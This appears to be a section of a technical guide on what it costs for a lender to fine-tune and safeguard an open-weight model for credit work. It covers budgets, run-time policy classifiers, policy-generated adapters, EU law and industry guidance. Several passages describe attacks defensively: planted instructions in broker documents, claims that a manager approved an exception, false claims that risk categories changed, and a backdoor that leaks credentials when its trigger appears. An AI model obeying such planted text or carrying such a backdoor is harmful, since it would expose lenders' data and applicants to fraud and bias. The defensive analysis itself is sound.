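The budget below, for a mid-sized open-weight model, assumes that staff cost $100 an hour and uses Scale AI's bill as the price of one training run. That bill was for reinforcement learning on a 74-billion-parameter model, so a short LoRA run on a smaller model would probably cost less.

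| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Checking 4,000 past decisions, three minutes each | $20,000 | Assumed |
| One training run | $186 | Scale AI's bill |
| Three more runs, to choose a learning rate and try another random seed | $558 | Scale AI's bill; number of runs assumed |
| Gradient projection, which roughly doubles the computation in all four runs | $744 | Calculated from Scale AI's bill |
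| Writing 210 refusals and 210 lawful counterparts, six minutes each | $4,200 | Assumed |
| General safety tests before and after: 20 GPU-hours, and 600 answers read at two minutes each | $2,138 | Scale AI's hourly price; the rest assumed |
| Manipulation tests for lending: 400 prompts written at ten minutes each, and 800 answers read | $9,333 | Assumed |
| Repair: 12 hours of engineering, and 400 more answers read | $2,533 | Assumed; the repair itself can take seconds |
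| Total | $39,692 | |

Checking the data accounts for half of the total cost, and testing for more than a quarter. All the computing costs about $1,630, or 4% of the total. If GPU prices doubled, the total would rise by about $1,630, whereas one extra minute on each loan file would add about $6,700.

A lender would still need to check its past decisions before training a model on them. Real records can be poor examples, as Shi and colleagues found with doctors' answers, and past loan decisions may contain unlawful bias that the model would learn. Checking a random sample first would show whether the files need a full review.

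Public test sets can reduce the cost of general tests. NVIDIA and its partners released Model Risk Bench, an open suite of tests for many of the risks of open models. Scale AI still had to write tests for risks that no existing test covered, and the lender would probably have to do the same for fair lending and false claims of authority. This is why the manipulation tests cost over four times as much as the general ones in the budget.

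Each update adds about $6,600 to the cost, including $3,700 for testing, if the lender checks 500 new files, retrains with protection, repeats both kinds of test on the new model and replaces a fifth of the manipulation prompts. In the first year, checking files remains the largest cost with quarterly updates, but with monthly updates testing costs more, at about $52,600 compared with $47,500 for checking files.

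### Running the finished model

The budget leaves out the cost of running the model. At Scale AI's hourly price, one GPU that runs day and night costs

$6.89 × 730 hours ≈ $5,030 a month

or about $60,000 a year, half as much again as building the first version. A long rental contract should be cheaper, and a lender that switches the machine off outside office hours might pay $1,500 a month. A self-hosted model costs the same to run whether or not the lender has fine-tuned it. But a provider can spread the cost of an unmodified model over many customers and charge each one only for its own requests, while a fine-tuned model may need a machine to itself.

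A lender that hosts its own model also has to secure it. The tasks listed in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, include access controls, monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content, and compliance with privacy and breach-notification rules. In return, applicants' data never have to leave the lender's systems.

Attackers can also raise a model's running costs by planting instructions that make it write far more text than the task needs. When Scale AI tested Bolt with such instructions, the model ignored 47% of them before safety training and 93% afterwards.

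Some ways of cutting costs make the model perform worse. When a question lacked a necessary fact, Scale AI's smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, flagged the omission 86% of the time with reasoning switched on and 37% with it off. A lender that switched reasoning off to save tokens might get confident recommendations on files with missing payslips.

### Rules in the prompt

The simplest alternative to fine-tuning is to include the lending policy in the prompt with every request. The weights stay the same, so the model keeps the refusal behavior it had on release. When the policy changes, the lender edits the prompt and retests.

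Instructions may also work better on an unmodified model. In the mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues, the instruction to ignore neighbourhood demographics helped the general-purpose model far more than the finance model.

Putting a policy in the prompt has two main weaknesses. A manipulator writes into the same context as the policy and can argue against it, for instance by claiming that a manager has approved an exception. The starting model may also lack the judgement to apply the policy. Nobody has tested whether a written policy would have corrected the credit-risk assistant's failures on fair lending.

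Long policies also cost money, because the model processes every rule for every request. To keep prompts short, the lender can instead store its policies in a searchable collection and add only the relevant passages to each prompt. But the model can't follow a rule that the search fails to find. If the collection includes outside documents, such as letters from brokers, manipulators can also plant instructions in them.

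### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

Older policy classifiers learn a fixed list of harms in training, so a company has to retrain them to add its own rules. A run-time policy classifier receives the rules as text with each request and judges whether the request breaks them. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such classifier, built at the American bank Capital One from a small Gemma model.

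AdaGuard gives a separate verdict on each rule and can reason before it answers. Reasoning helps with difficult cases but takes time, so the team trained the model to decide, rule by rule, whether it was worthwhile. They first trained it on examples with full reasoning, with none, and with reasoning only on difficult rules. Then they used reinforcement learning. Whenever the model chose to reason about a rule, the training program also asked it for a verdict without reasoning and compared the two:

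- If reasoning corrected a wrong verdict, the model earned 1.5 points.
- If reasoning spoiled a correct verdict, it lost 1.25 points.
- If both verdicts were wrong, it lost 0.75 points.
- If both were right, it earned 1 point on a difficult rule and 0.8 on an easy one.

A second model's rating of the reasoning then adjusted these scores. Without the comparison, the classifier soon reasoned about nearly every rule.

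The table shows results on policies that AdaGuard had not seen in training. The F1 score penalises both missed violations and false alarms.

| Classifier | F1 score | Average delay | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion weights) | 73.7 | 0.8 seconds | 3 |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 77.5 | 1.4 seconds | 21 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion), low reasoning | 86.7 | 8.1 seconds | 199 |
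| The same model, high reasoning | 77.7 | 63.0 seconds | 1,600 |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion), a general-purpose model | 88.8 | 3.9 seconds | 121 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.6 seconds | 116 |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 88.2 | 11.6 seconds | 1,069 |
| AdaGuard, choosing when to reason | 88.2 | 7.5 seconds | 669 |

Using reasoning selectively cut AdaGuard's delay by about a third without lowering its score. Turning reasoning off entirely cut the delay by nearly two thirds and lowered the score by only 1.6 points. Towards the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used on but made about 17% wrong that had been right, which offset most of the benefit. OpenAI's classifier performed worse with more reasoning.

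The general-purpose Gemma model scored highest, although nobody had trained it as a classifier, and it was faster than AdaGuard with reasoning. A lender could therefore start by giving an ordinary model its policy and asking for a verdict. AdaGuard's main advantage is that it is smaller and needs much less memory than a model with 26 billion weights.

The scores in the table may overstate how well these classifiers would apply lending rules. A request counts as a violation if it breaks any rule in the list, so a classifier can get credit for flagging the right request under the wrong rule. When each rule was scored separately, AdaGuard's F1 fell to 80.1. It was 90.0 on easy combinations of request and rule and 63.5 on hard ones, where the models that Kazemi Rad and colleagues used to rate difficulty tended to give different verdicts. Many fair-lending questions would probably be hard in this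 sense. The test policies were also synthetic and came from the same process as the training data.

AdaGuard checks only what the user writes. If a loan officer asks a harmless question about why an application failed and the assistant gives a biased reason, AdaGuard will not detect the bias. The lender would need to check the answers too, which adds another delay.

Delays can cost more than the tokens. If loan officers wait 7.5 seconds for the classifier on each of 10,000 requests a month, the lender loses about 21 hours of staff time, worth $2,100 at $100 an hour. Without reasoning, the loss is about $730. The 6.7 million tokens AdaGuard generates would cost about $7 at an assumed $1 per million. Running the classifier while the assistant drafts its answer would eliminate much of the wait.

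### Writing policies that software can enforce

A classifier needs clear rules. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy format that lawyers can read and software can apply. For each risk, the policy lists what an answer may and may not contain, how the assistant should decline, and which error code the system should record. For example, the lender's rule on religion could forbid any reference to an applicant's faith, allow reasons based on income and debts, and send violations to a compliance officer.

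Each file carries a version number, which helps an auditor link a decision to the rules in force at the time. IBM, where the team works, needed this record when it sought certification under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. The tools can also use the policy to generate training examples and adversarial test prompts, which could reduce the $6,700 that the worked budget allows for writing prompts. Staff should still write some of the test prompts, because generated ones may miss tricks that real brokers use.

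The format doesn't evaluate answers itself, so the team suggests enforcing the policy with Granite Guardian, IBM's policy classifier, which now accepts custom rules. The version that Kang and colleagues attacked missed most disguised violations. The current version may do better, but a lender should test it against attacks before relying on it.

One trick in those attacks was to claim that the risk categories had changed. A classifier that takes its rules from text might be especially vulnerable to this, since it has learned to accept new rules. Kazemi Rad and colleagues have not fully tested AdaGuard against malformed or badly written policies. They also warn that attackers could study a classifier's written reasoning to improve their jailbreaks, so the lender should keep that reasoning in internal logs.

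Even an imperfect classifier adds a second obstacle. Suppose that a set of jailbreaks works on the assistant 45% of the time and gets past the classifier 30% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.45 × 0.30 = 13.5% of cases. In practice, wording that gets past one model often gets past the other, so the true figure would lie between 13.5% and 30%.

NVIDIA recommends using classifiers at run time even for models with extra safety training. In its safety recipe for AI agents, such training raised a model's score on a security test from 56% to 63% with no measurable loss of accuracy, but many weaknesses remained. Companies following the recipe also recheck the model's accuracy on its task after this training.

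### Adapters generated from a policy

A lender that operates in many places may need a different set of policies in each. Ten optional policies give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many to train a separate adapter for each. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) instead trains one network that generates a LoRA adapter for whichever policies apply.

The network converts each policy into a list of numbers and combines only the lists for the active policies. It uses the result to produce the LoRA matrices A and B. Every layer of the model gets the same pair.

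To create the training data, the team asked the starting model to answer each harmful prompt under four conditions: no policy, only the relevant policy, all policies, and all policies except the relevant one. They trained the network to reproduce the answer that matched the active policies, then used preference training to favour it over the answer from the opposite condition. The finished model doesn't need the policy text in its prompt.

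The table shows the share of safe answers from two DeepSeek models on a held-out set of harmful prompts, as judged by Llama Guard 3, and the average number of tokens per request for the larger model.

| Method | Safe answers, 1.5 billion weights | Safe answers, 7 billion weights | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.8% | 80.0% | – |
| Policies in the prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% | 2,082 |
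| Separately trained model | 84.5% | 97.0% | 633 |
| Generated adapter | 90.1% | 97.6% | 577 |

The generated adapter was about as safe as a separately trained model and used less than a third of the tokens the prompt needed. On the smaller model, putting the policies in the prompt worked better than separate training. Both training methods taught safety directly, so the results don't show that training on loan files would make a model safer.

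The policies covered general harms such as violence, misinformation and privacy violations, not company rules. Pathmanathan and Huang showed that the network could handle new combinations of policies, but each of those policies had appeared in its training data. A lender would therefore have to train the network on the lender's own rules first and might have to retrain it after adding a rule.

Turning policies off sometimes affected others that were still active. When the team turned off the misinformation and privacy policies in the larger model, it mentioned them 77% and 52% less often in its reasoning, and its mentions of the sexual-content policy hardly changed. But when they turned off the privacy and sexual-content policies instead, mentions of the misinformation policy, which was still on, changed by 34%. An auditor would want to know why turning off some policies affected another.

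Pathmanathan and Huang did not compare how well the methods resist jailbreaks. Like fine-tuning, an adapter changes the model's behaviour, so the lender would have to run manipulation tests on the adapters it uses, including those for rare combinations of rules.

### Comparing the options

The figures in this table come from different tests, so they show the rough size of each cost rather than a ranking.

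| Option | Accuracy | Running cost and delay | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 93.6% safe answers in the larger DeepSeek model | 2,082 tokens per request; grows with the policy | Keeps the starting model's refusals, but users can argue with the rules |
| Retrieved passages | Depends on finding the right rule | Shorter prompts, plus a search for each request | Outside documents can carry planted instructions |
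| Run-time classifier | F1 of 88.2 on unfamiliar policies | About 670 extra tokens and 7.5 seconds, or 120 tokens and 2.6 seconds without reasoning | Adds a second obstacle; older classifiers often failed under attack |
| Generated adapter | 97.6% safe answers in the larger DeepSeek model | 577 tokens per request | Not compared under jailbreaks |
| Fine-tuning on company files | Usually better at the task | Short prompts, but possibly a dedicated machine | Often loses refusals unless protected or repaired |

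A company can combine these methods. For most lenders, a reasonable first version would be an unmodified model with the policy in its prompt and a classifier that checks both requests and answers. The lender could fine-tune only if this version made too many mistakes.

### How many requests would justify fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can save money on each request by making long prompts unnecessary. In Pathmanathan and Huang's test, a separately trained model used 1,449 fewer tokens per request than one with policies in its prompt. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this saves about 0.14 cents per request.

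The saving has to cover the extra cost of fine-tuning. A prompt-based system needs safety tests too, but only on one model, which would cost about $9,100 of the $39,700 budget. Fine-tuning therefore adds about $30,600 at the start. If the lender updates and retests either system quarterly, the new training files and runs add another $8,600 in the first year. Spread over 12 months, the extra cost is about $3,270 a month, so the break-even point is

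$3,270 / $0.00145 ≈ 2.3 million requests a month

At $10 per million tokens, the break-even point falls to about 230,000 requests a month. If the fine-tuned model also needs its own GPU and the unmodified one does not, the extra cost rises to $8,300 a month. The lender would then save the whole price of the prompt-based requests, and at $1 per million tokens it would break even at about four million requests a month. Many services charge less for text that repeats in every prompt, which would raise both break-even points.

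Shorter prompts would save a lender with 10,000 requests a month only about $14 on tokens, so they aren't a good reason to fine-tune. Better answers are a much stronger reason. The extra $3,270 comes to 33 cents per request, or about 12 seconds of a loan officer's time, and a dedicated GPU raises that to 83 cents, or 30 seconds. If fine-tuning saves officers more time than that per request on corrections, it pays for itself even with all the testing. The lender can measure this by timing officers with both versions during a trial.

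This calculation leaves out the cost of a successful manipulation, which could be larger than all the costs it includes. If a fine-tuned model approved one more fraudulent $50,000 loan a year, the expected loss could exceed the first-year cost of fine-tuning.

### Legal duties in the European Union

A company that modifies a model can take on legal duties of its own. The EU's AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) noted that the Act left unclear when the company becomes responsible. The EU's AI Office had indicated that very few companies would be affected.

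The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold at which a company becomes the provider of a model it modifies: the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third would be about 5 trillion. That is more than 800,000 times the lender's 6 million tokens, so the lender would not take on a model provider's duties.

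The lender's use of the model matters much more. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its rules for these systems have yet to take effect, but they require the provider to ensure accuracy and robustness. A lender that builds a credit assistant and uses it under its own name would probably count as its provider, even if it only wrote a prompt and left the weights unchanged. It would then have to pay for testing.

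### Whether to regulate companies that modify models

Williams and colleagues examine whether the law should place more duties directly on companies that modify models. The main argument for this is that rules for the original developer achieve little if the next company can undo the developer's safeguards. The modifier is also the only one who knows what it changed. A company that trained only on harmless data may not look for damage unless required to.

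The main argument against regulating everyone who modifies a model is that they range from individuals to large corporations, and regulators could not supervise them all. Testing rules would also burden small firms most, since the tests in the worked budget cost about the same for a lender with 500 customers as for one with 500,000. Small firms may also know too little about the original model to test it well.

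Governments could instead require the original developers to limit the damage, for example by restricting what customers can change. A developer can do this through its own fine-tuning service but has little control over weights that anyone can download. Strict rules could also lead developers to block useful modifications. A lighter option is to clarify how liability law applies to those who modify models and to publish voluntary guidance.

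Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers, with targeted rules for modifiers that can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. This seems sensible for weapons and cyberattacks, which are their main concern. It would do less for fair lending, because the original developer may never have trained the relevant behaviour. Financial regulators already supervise lenders and are better placed to ask for test results from the finished system.

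### The NVIDIA and Microsoft guidance

In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published voluntary guidance for companies that use open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, describing it as a shared set of risk categories, evaluations and controls. The guidance divides the risks into five groups (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias) and 30 more specific types.

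Under the guidance, much of the cost of securing the model falls on the company that deploys it. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that such a company may have to supply controls that a provider would otherwise run. The guidance also warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance. The risk also depends on how the model is used and the safeguards around it, so the guidance doesn't treat open weights as dangerous in themselves.

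Its first recommendation is to check where a model came from before testing its behavior. A cryptographic signature can confirm that the downloaded file is the one its developer published, and the company should record a missing signature as an open risk. The check costs little compared with a safety test and covers a risk that testing can miss. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in a small open model. When the model ran in a coding tool and met its trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. A safety test that didn't include the trigger would have missed the backdoor.

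Fine-tuning changes the model file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The lender has to sign each new version and record that version's starting model, training data and test results. A signature can't reveal a backdoor that the original publisher put in the model.
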